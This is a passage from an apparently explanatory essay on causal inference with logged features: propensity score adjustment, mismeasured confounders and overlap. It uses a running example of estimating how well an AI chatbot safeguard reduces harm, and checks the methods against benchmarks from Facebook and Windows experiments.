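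The analyst might instead estimate the effect on the treated. Using the original proxy and the untreated accounts, the analyst would predict that the 12,500 treated accounts would have produced about 189 harmful events without the safeguard. They actually produced 309.5, so the safeguard appears to have caused about 120 events, when in fact it prevented 309.5.

### When does the estimate lie between the crude figure and the truth?

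Epidemiologists cited for three decades, without proof, the result that adjusting for a misclassified binary confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted estimate and the one adjusted for the true confounder. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) proved it in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, but found that it needs more conditions than people had assumed. The error in the proxy must be nondifferential, meaning that it does not depend on the treatment or the outcome once the true confounder is given. The confounder's effect must also be monotonic, meaning that it changes the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated units.

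Ogburn and VanderWeele also constructed data in which monotonicity fails because the confounder raises the risk among the treated, from 2% to 10%, but lowers it among the untreated, from 9% to 0.5%. The true risk ratio is 1.246 and the crude one is 1.244, but adjusting for a faulty version of the confounder gives 1.203, so adjustment makes a nearly correct estimate worse. Harmful intent should increase harm with or without a safeguard, but it could predict less recorded harm with the safeguard if the company counts only harm on its own service. A block might drive nearly every attacker to a competitor, leaving fewer recorded events among blocked attackers than among ordinary users. An analyst worried about this could estimate the effect on the treated, for which Ogburn and VanderWeele prove the in-between result without assuming monotonicity.

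Confounders with more than two levels need another condition. Hermann Brenner showed that adjusting for a mismeasured confounder of this kind can increase the bias or even reverse its direction, although an earlier simulation study had suggested that it also gives partial control. To deal with this, Ogburn and VanderWeele required the errors to be tapered in a 2013 paper. For a confounder with ordered levels, this means roughly that levels nearer the true one are more likely to be recorded. If the levels of intent are "ordinary", "curious about harmful topics" and "malicious", a malicious user should be recorded as curious at least as often as ordinary. Attackers who avoid suspicious topics altogether would violate this condition.

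Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the result to data with many other features. Let U be an unmeasured confounder with ordered levels, U′ the noisy measurement of it that the features provide, and C the confounders that the data do record. The theorem assumes that

- the error in U′ is tapered, and nondifferential given C;
- the expected outcome E[Y | A, U, C] is monotone in U;
- the probability of treatment E[A | U, C] is monotone in U.

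The effect adjusted for all measured features then lies between the true effect and the effect adjusted for the measured confounders alone. The table above has no measured confounders, so the latter is the crude estimate.

Each monotone relationship must keep the same direction at every value of C, and the one for treatment can easily fail this condition when a classifier decides who is treated. Across all accounts, people with harmful intent may be more likely to trigger a biology safeguard. But among accounts that often discuss pathogens, honest vaccine researchers may trigger it more often than attackers who choose their words carefully. The theorem would not apply to such data. It also requires the confounder's levels to be ordered, and intentions to write malware, make a toxin or harass a former partner have no natural order.

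*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) covers many cases that the tapered condition does not, including continuous confounders. Instead of tapering, it requires high values of the proxy to become relatively more likely as the confounder rises. This is true, for example, if the proxy is the confounder plus independent bell-shaped noise, or if it only records which range the confounder falls into. The paper proves the result for risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios, still assuming nondifferential error.

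Some of these conditions have consequences that an analyst can check. If the confounder raises both treatment and harm, both should be more common among flagged accounts, and adjustment should lower the treated group's average risk and raise the untreated group's. The running example passes these checks. The safeguard reached 33% of flagged accounts and 11% of the others, and adjustment lowers the treated risk from 2.48% to 1.39% and raises the untreated risk from 0.65% to 0.76%. In *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, Peña (2020) proved that for a yes/no confounder and a yes/no proxy, if the outcome is monotone in the proxy, it must also be monotone in the confounder. Ogburn and VanderWeele's preprint had stated the opposite. Peña's result lets an analyst use data to support an assumption about the unobserved confounder, but the proof assumes nondifferential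 error, which the analyst can't verify without observing intent.

When the conditions hold, the adjusted ratio is a bound on the true ratio. In the running example, the crude ratio is 3.8 and the adjusted ratio is 1.8, so the true ratio is at most 1.8, and the safeguard could be harmful or very effective. The better proxy gave an adjusted ratio of 0.79, which would mean that the safeguard prevents at least 21% of harmful events. A partly adjusted estimate is therefore most useful when it is on the opposite side of 1 from the crude one.

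The theorems do not establish how close the adjusted estimate is to the truth. Peña drew 10,000 random versions of a problem with one yes/no confounder and one yes/no proxy. The adjusted risk difference lay between the crude and true values in 94% of them, including most of those that violated monotonicity, but it was typically nearer to the crude value. In the running example, adjustment removes about half of the error in the risk difference. That is more than is typical in Peña's draws, but the adjusted estimate still has the wrong sign.

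Ogburn and VanderWeele prove that when the outcome is monotone in a yes/no confounder, raising a proxy's sensitivity or specificity from any level above 50% reduces the bias. Without monotonicity, a more accurate proxy can make the estimate worse. The derivations and simulations in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* show that an artefact led some later work to suggest that less reliable measurement might sometimes remove more bias in ordinary correlation analyses too.

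### Weakening the link in simulated patients

Zhang and colleagues used simulated data to study what happens when measured covariates only partly determine a hidden confounder. Each dataset had 5,000 patients and 100 yes/no covariates, ten of which were ordinary measured confounders. They built one further confounder as a weighted sum of about ten covariates plus random noise, and hid it from some of the methods. They set the true treatment effect at 2 and varied the noise variance from 0.0001 to 10,000, with 50 datasets at each level.

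When there was little noise, LSPS without the hidden confounder did almost as well as a method that adjusted for every confounder, including the hidden one. As the noise grew, its estimates moved away from the truth until they matched those of a method that adjusted only for the ten measured confounders. LSPS stayed between the two methods, as Theorem 2 predicts. The ten-confounder method did not benefit from pinpointing even when the noise was small, because it left out the covariates that carried information about the hidden confounder.

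The design favours LSPS because the hidden confounder was a weighted sum of covariates, and treatment depended on it through the same logistic curve that LSPS fits. When the noise was negligible, the propensity model had exactly the right form. A rule that depended on combinations of features would have been a harder test.

More importantly, the researchers generated the confounder from the covariates, whereas real proxies are usually effects of the confounder. Diabetes leads to blood tests and prescriptions, and an intention to write malware leads to questions about malware. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't represent this causal direction. A finite number of noisy effects does not normally determine their cause. In the running example, 46% of flagged accounts and 1.1% of unflagged accounts have harmful intent, while pinpointability would require each figure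 to be 0% or 100%. Adding proxies moves such figures closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose the confounder is a normally distributed trait and each feature equals that trait plus independent noise of the same variance. After m features, the unexplained share of the trait's variance is 1/(m + 1), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

The simulation is also a poor guide to how much noise LSPS can tolerate. About ten covariates contributed a variance of roughly 2.5 to the hidden confounder, so they explained about half of its variance when the noise variance was also 2.5, and almost none at 10,000. But the noise was part of the confounder too, and so affected both treatment and outcome. Adding noise therefore weakened the proxies and strengthened the confounding, and the growth in bias reflects both changes. At the highest noise level, the noise alone almost determined who was treated.

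### Hiding known confounders in medical records

Researchers can use real medical data to test whether the features carry information about a confounder left out of the analysis. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier studies of blood pressure drugs that adjusted for about 60,000 covariates. Most of the databases lacked an obvious confounder, the patient's blood pressure before treatment, but one had it. In that database, adjusting for everything except blood pressure nearly balanced the treatment groups on blood pressure too, and the estimated effect was identical to the estimate that included it.

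A follow-up study removed whole classes of variables from the propensity model and checked whether they were still balanced. Without any diagnoses in the model, the drugs and procedures still balanced the diagnoses. Without anything to do with cardiology, including diagnoses, procedures and drugs, the rest of the record still balanced the cardiology variables. A model with only demographic variables did not balance the other variables, so the method needed many features to work.

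These results are encouraging for medicine, where records contain a lot of overlapping information. A patient with heart failure has a diagnosis code, several prescriptions, scans and visits to a specialist, and doctors record other illnesses that tend to accompany it. Usage logs contain no comparable set of records about a user's intent. The tests also hide only variables that the database had recorded, and variables that nobody could record may be harder to reconstruct from the rest. If a company dropped all its topic labels and found that the remaining features still balanced them, it would learn that the logged features predict one another, but not whether they predict intent.

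Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect estimates. They compared the risk of heart attack and chronic kidney disease between new users of two blood pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril. Type 2 diabetes is a known confounder for both outcomes. They estimated each effect with LSPS, using more than 60,000 covariates, and again with about 30 covariates that experts had chosen for similar studies. They then removed diabetes and the drugs that treat it from the covariates and reran both methods. The hazard ratios for kidney disease were as follows.

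| Method | With diabetes variables | Without diabetes variables | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPS | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97) | 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92) | 0.05 |
| Manual selection | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.83) | 0.09 |

Hiding diabetes moved the LSPS estimate about half as far as it moved the manual estimate. The pattern was similar for heart attacks. The other 60,000 covariates seem to have contained much of the information about diabetes, though not all of it, since the LSPS estimate still moved.

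This is evidence that the estimate is stable, but it can't show that the estimate is close to the truth, because nobody knows the true hazard ratio for these patients. Both methods could be wrong in the same direction because of some other confounder. An estimate that adjusts for nothing would also be stable, since removing the diabetes variables would not change it. The LSPS result is more informative because its estimate without the diabetes variables, 0.84, was close to what both methods gave with them.

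### The deconfounder and its critics

Two of Zhang's co-authors, Yixin Wang and David Blei, had earlier relied on pinpointability in a method called the deconfounder, which provoked a long argument among statisticians. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) considers problems with many treatments at once. Its main example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because action films hire particular actors and also tend to earn more than comedies. Even if genre is missing from the data, the combinations of actors who appear together still provide information about it.

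The deconfounder is an attempt to use that trace. The analyst first fits a factor model, which explains the pattern of casts by a few hidden variables per film and treats the actors' appearances as independent of one another given those variables. The analyst then uses the model to estimate the hidden variables for each film, and adjusts for these estimates as a "substitute confounder". The method assumes that no unmeasured confounder affects only one treatment, since such a confounder would not create a pattern among several treatments. In a 2019 reply to critics, Wang and Blei agreed that pinpointing makes the hidden confounder "effectively" observed, and said that the method is based on this.

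*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) argues that making the treatments independent of one another does not always remove confounding. In its simplest counterexample, two independent treatments are each present with probability one half, and a potential outcome equals 1 when exactly one treatment is present and 0 otherwise. Each treatment alone is unrelated to the potential outcome. A factor model therefore has no pattern to explain, even though the two treatments together determine the potential outcome completely.

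Wang and Blei answered in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions by using a substitute confounder that is not a function of the treatments. They also restated those assumptions more strictly. Ogburn and colleagues then agreed that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding, but pointed out that the assumptions undermine the original theorems. Those theorems use the expected outcome for every combination of treatments and confounder, and most combinations are impossible if the treatments determine the confounder.

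If a film's genre can always be determined from its cast, no film with that cast exists in any other genre, so the data cannot separate the effect of the cast from the effect of the genre. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that recovering the confounder from the treatments violates overlap in this way. D'Amour also proved that when there is confounding, the data can't determine the effects without further assumptions about how the treatments and confounder influence the outcome. In one numerical example, the same data were consistent with effects of the opposite sign to the true ones and with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones.

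LSPS avoids this problem because its features are not the treatments. An account's past messages could reveal its intent exactly while chance still decided whether it met the safeguard, so accounts with the same intent could appear in both groups. Overlap fails only if the features or the intent also determine the treatment. Classifiers can create this risk, but it is separate from the deconfounder's problem. LSPS also doesn't fit a factor model, so it isn't affected by the fact that different hidden variables can explain the same pattern. Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when treatments affect one another, as they do in a time series. Theorem 1 allows features to affect one another, which matters here because what a user asks today often depends on what the chatbot answered yesterday.

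Another objection does carry over to noisy chat features. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, showed that pinpointing requires each confounder to affect infinitely many treatments, with effects that don't fade too quickly as the number of treatments grows. In the simplest case of their linear model, with one confounder and all its effects and variances set to 1, a regression on m treatments has a bias of 1/(m + 1) for each treatment, or 0.09 with ten treatments and 0.001 with a thousand. But if the confounder's influence on each treatment shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, the bias shrinks only at the rate 1/√m. In D'Amour's version, the treatment effects shrink just as fast, so the relative error never falls. Likewise, thousands of chat features help much less if each new one is only faintly related to intent.

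Grimmer and colleagues also proved that under the deconfounder's own assumptions, an ordinary regression on all the treatments becomes unbiased as their number grows, so the factor model is unnecessary. This mildly supports LSPS, which also puts all the features directly into a regression. The results on real data are less encouraging. When Grimmer and colleagues reanalysed the film data, both the deconfounder and ordinary regression attributed $15.5 billion of revenue to Stan Lee, the comics writer who appears in Marvel films for a total of about 200 seconds. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable results. Budget affects the hiring of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder that the cast lists were supposed to reveal, but data on hundreds of actors did not replace it.

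The counterexamples of Ogburn and colleagues apply here in one respect. Balance on every feature doesn't rule out confounding, just as a well-fitting factor model doesn't. LSPS also needs a counterpart to the deconfounder's assumption about confounders that affect a single treatment, because it can't correct for a confounder that affects exposure and harm but leaves no trace in the features. Suppose someone plans a crime offline and opens an account only to ask the one question that triggers the safeguard. Before the index time, the account has no history, so it looks like any other new account no matter how many features are added.

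## How close has it come to randomised experiments on online platforms?

A company can't work out from theory how much information its logs contain about its users' intent. But if it has also run a randomised experiment on the same treatment, it can measure how well adjusting for logged features worked. The gap between the experimental estimate and the adjusted estimate from the logs is the error that adjustment left, apart from chance and any differences between the people in the two samples.

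A benchmark needs a large sample to show whether adjustment removes bias. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, note that two earlier comparisons had only 445 and 202 participants. Even the unadjusted estimates in those studies were statistically indistinguishable from the experimental ones, so there was no clear bias for adjustment to remove. Online platforms have millions of users, and researchers have compared adjusted estimates from logs with large experiments on link sharing and advertising at Facebook and on a new feature of Microsoft's Windows. None of these benchmarks involves an AI safeguard or uses LSPS exactly as it is used in medicine, so they apply to safeguards only by analogy.

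### Link sharing at Facebook

Eckles and Bakshy wanted to know how much more likely people are to share a link when a friend has shared it. Friends tend to have similar interests, which confounds the estimate. Someone who reads the New York Times probably has friends who read it too, and might share one of its articles without ever seeing a friend's post. Simply comparing people whose friends shared a link with people whose friends didn't would therefore overstate the friends' influence.

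The experiment randomised user-link pairs. For a small random share of pairs, Facebook's News Feed hid all friends' posts of the link from the user, but the company recorded the posts it would have shown. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users whose feed hid it. Seeing the post therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely (95% interval 6.5 to 7.0).

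Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with pairs in which the user happened not to have seen a friend's post. The experiment had about 215 million observations, and the new control group had about 660 million. The exposed group stayed the same, so the new estimate could go wrong only by misjudging how often exposed users would have shared the link anyway. A study of a safeguard's effect on treated accounts must likewise estimate how much harm those accounts would have caused without it.

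The method was similar to LSPS. Eckles and Bakshy fitted a separate logistic regression for each of about 3,700 web domains, such as nytimes.com, to predict exposure. They used an L2 penalty, which shrinks the coefficients of all features but, unlike LASSO, does not set any of them to zero. They then sorted the pairs into strata by propensity score and weighted each stratum by its number of exposed pairs. They repeated the analysis with different sets of features.

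| Features in the propensity model | Number | Estimated risk ratio | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison within domains only) | 0 | 28.5 | 0% |
| Age and gender | 2 | 22.5 | 28% |
| Age, gender and general activity | 15 | 20.0 | 39% |
| The same 15, plus past sharing from every other domain | 3,718 | 11.6 | 78% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same domain | 3 | 8.9 | 90% |
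| The 15, plus past sharing from the same domain | 16 | 8.8 | 91% |
| All features | 3,719 | 7.4 | 97% |
| Randomised experiment | | 6.8 | |

The unadjusted estimate was more than 300% too high. After adjustment for all the features, the estimate was less than 10% too high, and its interval of 6.7 to 8.2 included the experimental result. This is the best evidence from a platform that adjusting for thousands of logged behaviours can bring an estimate close to the experimental result.

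Most of the bias reduction came from one feature, a count of the links from the same domain that the user had shared in the previous six months. Adjusting for this count, age and gender removed 90% of the bias. Adjusting for 3,718 features without this count gave a ratio of 11.6, which is 71% too high, so an analyst who had not logged it would have been badly wrong even with thousands of other features.

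The thousands of other features, which were not chosen for their relevance to any particular domain, still raised the share of bias removed from 39% to 78% when the closest behaviour was missing, and from 91% to 97% when it was present. Eckles and Bakshy mention that an analyst could also count every word in a person's Facebook communications and use each count as a feature. They did not try this, so their study gives no direct evidence about features made from text, and text would make up much of a chat log.

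Adjustment also failed where the behaviour was new. Eckles and Bakshy divided the domains into five groups by how many people had shared links from them before the study. In the least popular group, the estimates were all similarly biased, whichever features the model used. Hardly anyone had shared links from those domains before, so the most useful feature was zero for nearly every user. More than 58% of exposures came from the most popular tenth of domains, so the overall success mostly reflects well-established habits.

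The size of the error also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. People rarely share a link they have not seen a friend post, so the plain comparison overstated the difference in sharing rates by only 13%, although it overstated the ratio more than fourfold. In a safeguard study, the analyst must estimate the rate of harm without the safeguard. That rate should be the larger of the two, because a safeguard is supposed to reduce harm, so the difference would not be protected from error in the same way.

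Suppose a safeguard halves harm among the accounts it reaches, and the analyst underestimates how much harm there would have been without it by the same factors as in the Facebook study. With no adjustment, the estimated risk ratio would be 2.1 instead of the true 0.5. With 3,718 features but no closely related past behaviour, it would be 0.85, so the safeguard would seem to prevent only 15% of harmful events. With all the features, it would be 0.55, which is close enough for most decisions.

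### Advertising at Facebook

A later study at the same company, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), used more features, but its estimates were much further from the experimental results. It analysed 663 advertising experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million users.

Each time an advertising slot becomes available, Facebook holds an auction to decide which advertisement to show, based on the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the advertisement. In the experiments, Facebook also entered the advertisement under study in auctions for control users, but showed the runner-up if it won. Control users therefore saw what they would have seen without the campaign. In the median experiment, 77% of users in the test group saw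 the advertisement at least once.

Gordon and colleagues imitated a campaign without an experiment by discarding the control group and comparing exposed with unexposed users inside the test group. These users differ in more than exposure, because people who spend more time online have more chances to see an advertisement and to buy something, and because the auction favours users whom Facebook expects to respond.

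The researchers had over 5,000 features for each user. Most were interests, such as cooking or a genre of film. About 500 others covered the user's account, devices, activity, Facebook's prediction of how the user would respond to the advertisement, and up to a month of the user's earlier actions on the advertiser's site. They used these features in deep learning models, first for stratification by propensity score and then for double machine learning.

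They measured each effect as a lift, the percentage by which the advertisement increased an action among the users who saw it. The median lifts were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

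The best of these methods estimated that a typical campaign raised late-stage actions such as purchases by about 25%, when the actual increase was 5%. These figures are medians, which can hide errors that cancel out, but the individual estimates were also poor. Where an experiment had found a statistically significant effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from it in 75% of cases, and the propensity score estimate in 91%.

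Both adjustment methods came closer to the experimental result than the unadjusted comparison did in roughly four out of five cases, and increased the error in the rest. Double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the cases, but the initial bias was so large that removing half of it still left a useless estimate.

Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". To correct for Facebook's selection of users, an analyst would have to model whether the advertisement took part in each auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. The auctions depended on detailed data that advertising platforms typically do not keep for this purpose. Most of the analysts' features dated from the Sunday before the campaign, and the Facebook prediction they used for each user's response dated from the first auction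 that considered that user. The delivery system kept updating its predictions throughout the campaign, so it selected users on more recent information than the analysts had.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the study could not test it by adding the missing data. Gordon and colleagues cite some support from Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system that recorded data for each bid request, then used the data to recover an experimental result. They think the approach needs more evidence from larger platforms and more campaigns. Recording the data would also be expensive, because Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points.

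The advertising results also limit what one can conclude from the link-sharing study. Gordon and colleagues had data on past outcomes, but these were not enough to reproduce the experimental results. One possible reason is that purchases often follow from a recent need, whereas sharing articles from a favourite newspaper is a lasting habit. Someone who has just decided to buy a sofa will visit furniture shops online and be shown furniture advertisements, but their purchases over the previous month may show no sign of the decision.

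The errors were smaller when advertisers looked for new customers than when they targeted people who had probably already dealt with them (remarketing). Gordon and colleagues speculate that remarketing adds a form of selection that was hard to correct with their methods. A safeguard that responds to an account's earlier behaviour selects people in much the same way. The errors also grew with the share of users who saw the advertisement, perhaps because fewer unexposed users were left for comparison.

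### A new feature in Windows

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) examines a Windows feature that users could choose directly, unlike the treatments in the Facebook studies. Owners could switch it on in their settings, and 4.5% of the 445,286 devices in the observational sample had it on. Microsoft also ran an experiment on 435,170 devices whose owners had not switched it on, and enabled it for a random 2.6% of them. Both samples cover the same two weeks of December 2022.

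Young and Dillon studied the feature's effect on one targeted outcome, which was either present or absent on each device, and on a general measure of device performance. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature or the outcomes were. The logs contained only about a dozen variables, such as time spent on the device and in each browser, the manufacturer, the region and the kind of user, and no earlier measurements of either outcome. Owners who opted in used their devices more, for about 54 hours in two weeks compared with 38 for the others.

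Young and Dillon first dropped the 32% of devices that had too little overlap, nearly all of which had owners who were very unlikely to opt in. This alone reduced the unadjusted difference in general performance between devices with and without the feature from 1.21 to 0.55. A doubly robust estimator then gave an effect of 0.206, compared with 0.210 in the experiment for the same range of devices.

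The agreement is this close partly by luck. The standard errors were about 0.06 and 0.08, so the study could easily have missed an error almost as large as the effect. But the improvement over the plain difference of 0.55 is too large to be due to chance, and four simpler estimators also gave intervals that included the experimental result.

The choice of model and its settings mattered almost as much as the features. Young and Dillon tried several kinds of machine learning models, with and without careful tuning. Models that better predicted opting in and the outcome tended to give estimates closer to the benchmark, and the worst models did no better than the plain comparison. With its default settings, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave an effect of −55 because its propensity weights were so unstable.

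LASSO, the type of model that LSPS uses, predicted opting in less well than the best tree-based model, even after tuning. The trees could represent combinations of features that LASSO's weighted sum cannot. The dataset also had only a dozen variables, which left few for the LASSO penalty to remove, so the result is weak evidence about how the two would compare with tens of thousands of variables.

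No method reproduced the experimental result for the targeted outcome. The feature reduced that outcome by 43% in the experiment, but the best estimate from the observational sample was a 54% reduction, hardly different from the plain comparison. This estimate had the right sign and was roughly the right size, which might be enough for a decision to release the feature, but it would mislead a company that had to weigh the benefit against a cost. It also passed a common sensitivity check more easily than the accurate estimate did.

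Young and Dillon suspect that at least one confounder was missing. The team that supplied the data had used a standard set of variables that it uses in many analyses. These variables explained about 13% of the variation in general performance, but among devices with the new feature they predicted the targeted outcome hardly better than guessing. The model's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it, was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

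Part of the gap may arise because the experiment excluded devices whose owners had already switched on the feature. Those owners may have used it more, or had it for longer, and so experienced a larger effect. If so, 54% could be closer than 43% to the true effect for them, even if 43% is right for everyone else. A company would face the same problem if it tested a safeguard on users who had not chosen it and then used the result to judge an estimate for users who had.

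The observational data were more reliable for ranking groups than for measuring effects. In the experiment, the estimated reduction in the targeted outcome ranged from 23 to 46 percentage points across groups of devices. In the observational sample, the groups ranked in the same order, but the estimated reductions ranged from 41 to 56 points. A company might therefore learn from its logs which users a treatment affects most, even when the estimated effect is too high for every group.

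### What separates success from failure?

Adjusting for features removes the bias from a confounder if, among units with the same features, the confounder is unrelated to exposure or unrelated to the potential outcomes.

Adjusting for a complete record of how the platform selected users would remove the link between user intent and exposure. Adjusting for features that predict the outcome well can weaken the link between intent and the outcome. The best such feature is often a past measurement of the outcome, because whatever caused the behaviour before may still be causing it. The four results only partly fit these conditions.

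| Case | Past version of the outcome | Record of the selection process | Prediction of the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link sharing (Eckles and Bakshy) | Six months | Friends' behaviour not among the features | Higher scores went with more sharing, at least for nytimes.com | Ratio less than 10% too high |
| Advertising (Gordon and colleagues) | Up to one month | Auction data missing | Median AUC of 0.79 | Median lifts three to five times too high |
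| Windows, general outcome (Young and Dillon) | None | Owners' reasons unknown | About 13% of variation | 0.206 against 0.210 |
| Windows, targeted outcome (Young and Dillon) | None | Owners' reasons unknown | AUC of 0.54 among treated devices | 54% fall against 43% |

The advertising study failed despite having past outcomes and fairly good predictions, which fits the view that the missing auction data caused the failure. The estimate for the general Windows outcome was right, even without past values of that outcome or a record of why owners opted in. Young and Dillon's description suggests that this was because the logs directly measured heavy use, which seems to have been the most important confounder. Heavy users had more occasions to notice the feature and also put more strain on their devices.

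Four results are too few to establish a rule. The conditions are more useful for spotting estimates that are likely to be wrong than for confirming that an estimate is right.

### Has the account done it before?

For a chatbot safeguard, the nearest equivalent of past sharing from the same domain would be earlier harm of the same kind by the same account. Such records are likely to be scarce. Suppose the service in the running example had logged harmful events over an equally long period before it had the safeguard, and had not banned anyone. Suppose also that earlier and later events are related only through intent. About 1,190 accounts would then have an earlier event on record: 1,000 of the 5,000 with harmful intent and 190 of the others.

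Adjusting for this record would lower the estimated risk ratio from 3.8 to 3.0 for the average effect, and to 2.0 for the effect on the treated. Both estimates are still above 1, which wrongly suggests that the safeguard increases risk. Among accounts with an earlier event, the ratio would be 0.69, so the safeguard would correctly appear protective. But 80% of the accounts with harmful intent have no earlier event, and among all accounts without one the ratio would be 3.7. The Facebook study had the same problem with unpopular domains, where the best feature was zero for almost everyone.

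In practice, the record of past misuse would be even less complete, because companies often ban accounts once they confirm serious misuse, and the person may return with a new account that has no history. A more capable model may also make new kinds of misuse possible, and no account can have an earlier record of those.

Common behaviours that resemble the outcome are more promising proxies for intent than earlier harm itself. Examples include requests for help evading detection and requests that the model refused before the safeguard existed. How useful past behaviour is likely to be also depends on the type of harm. Someone in recurring distress may have had several similar conversations before a new safeguard arrives, whereas someone planning an attack might ask about it only once.

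### Does the log record why the safeguard applied?

A company that runs its own classifier could do much better than Facebook's advertising analysts. It can store each request's score, the threshold and the classifier version when the decision is made. It needs to record them then, because rescoring the requests months later with a retrained classifier would not give the scores that determined who encountered the safeguard. Weekly account summaries would repeat the weakness of the advertising data, in which the system acted on newer information than the analysts had.

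Even a perfect record of the classifier's decisions would capture only part of the selection, because it would show why the safeguard applied to a request but not why the user wrote the request. If the unit of analysis is the account, exposure depends on how many messages a person sends and what they contain, and intent influences both. Advertising has a similar problem, since a user had to visit Facebook before any auction could take place.

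Applications for fewer safeguards are another source of data. If the company decides them only on their contents and keeps them all, an analyst can compare approved and rejected applicants who submitted similar applications. A comparison between approved applicants and ordinary users would still be confounded, because the records don't explain why some users apply and others don't.

Selection is easiest to reconstruct when the system chooses at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms log what an algorithm showed a user, something else it could have shown, and the relative probability of the two. It shows that analysts can use such data to identify certain average effects even when unobserved confounders influence both the user's preferences and which two items were candidates. Generative models already calculate suitable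 probabilities as they choose each token, or fragment of text.

Some safeguards might fit this scheme. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse a borderline request once and answer the same request another time. If the company logged the probability of each response, it could treat these occasions as small experiments, whatever the user intended. A classifier that blocks every request above a fixed score doesn't vary in this way, so overlap fails even though the score fully determines which requests are blocked.

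### Do the features predict harm?

This is the easiest condition to check. An analyst can fit a model of harmful events on some of the untreated accounts and test how well it predicts events in accounts left out of the fitting. If its predictions are close to guessing, as they were for treated devices in the Windows study, the features probably miss something important, and the analyst has little reason to expect adjustment to work. When harm is rare, even this check needs a large log.

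A high AUC is less informative than a low one. In the running example, the yes/no proxy for harmful intent alone predicts harmful events among untreated accounts with an AUC of 0.76, close to the 0.79 in the advertising study. Yet adjusting for that proxy still left a risk ratio of 1.8.

Perfect knowledge of intent would raise the AUC only to 0.84, because most accounts with harmful intent cause no harmful event during the study and some other accounts do. Here, a safeguard that halves harm seems to increase it by 80% when the AUC is 0.76 rather than 0.84. The analyst would not know that 0.84 was the maximum, and might consider 0.76 respectable for such a rare outcome.

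## Can features reveal intent and still leave comparable groups?

Adding features can improve predictions of harm and capture intent more closely, but overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the features improve. Intent influences which users encounter the safeguard, so features that separate malicious users from harmless ones also tend to separate treated accounts from untreated ones. If the features predict exposure almost perfectly, almost no untreated accounts resemble the treated ones.

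### How similar do the groups have to be?

D’Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, turned this tension into a theorem. It concerns strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to keep some distance η from 0 and 1:

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

Many methods assume this stronger condition because extreme scores make estimates unstable. In a weighted analysis, a treated account with a score of 0.001 counts as a thousand accounts.

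By Bayes' rule, limits on the score also limit how much more common any set of features can be in one group than in the other. Let P be the treated share of accounts. The frequency of a set of features among treated accounts, divided by its frequency among untreated ones, must lie between

b = [(1 − P)/P] × [η/(1 − η)] and c = [(1 − P)/P] × [(1 − η)/η]

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the lists of feature averages among treated and untreated accounts. The theorem is that strict overlap implies

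‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ ≤ min{ √[s₀(1 − b)(c − 1)], √[s₁(1 − 1/c)(1/b − 1)] }

The left side is the square root of the summed squared differences. On the right, s₀ and s₁ are the largest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrices in the untreated and treated groups. They stay small when the features are unrelated and grow when many features rise and fall together. Nothing else on the right depends on the number of features, p. The average absolute difference across the features is therefore at most the right side divided by √p.

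Suppose the two groups are equally large, all scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the features are independent yes/no variables within each group. Then b is 1/9 and c is 9, so (1 − b)(c − 1) is 7.11. A yes/no variable has a variance of at most 0.25, so s₀ is at most 0.25. The average difference is therefore at most √(0.25 × 7.11)/√p, or about 1.33/√p. With 10,000 features, the limit is about 0.013, so if half of the untreated accounts had used a typical phrase, at most about 51.3% of the treated accounts could have used it.

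The limit is so tight because small differences across features add up. The last column below shows the case where every feature differs by five percentage points, occurring in 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other.

| Independent features | Largest average difference that strict overlap allows | Accounts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 if every feature differs by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 points | 94% |
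| 1,000 | 4.2 points | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | Fewer than one in a million |

Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee strict overlap. With 100 features, a difference of five points is well below the limit, but 6% of accounts still have scores outside the range. The limit applies to the average difference, so a few features can differ much more. But if 90% of treated accounts and 10% of untreated ones had a single feature, it would produce scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on its own, and every other independent feature would have to be perfectly balanced for strict overlap to hold.

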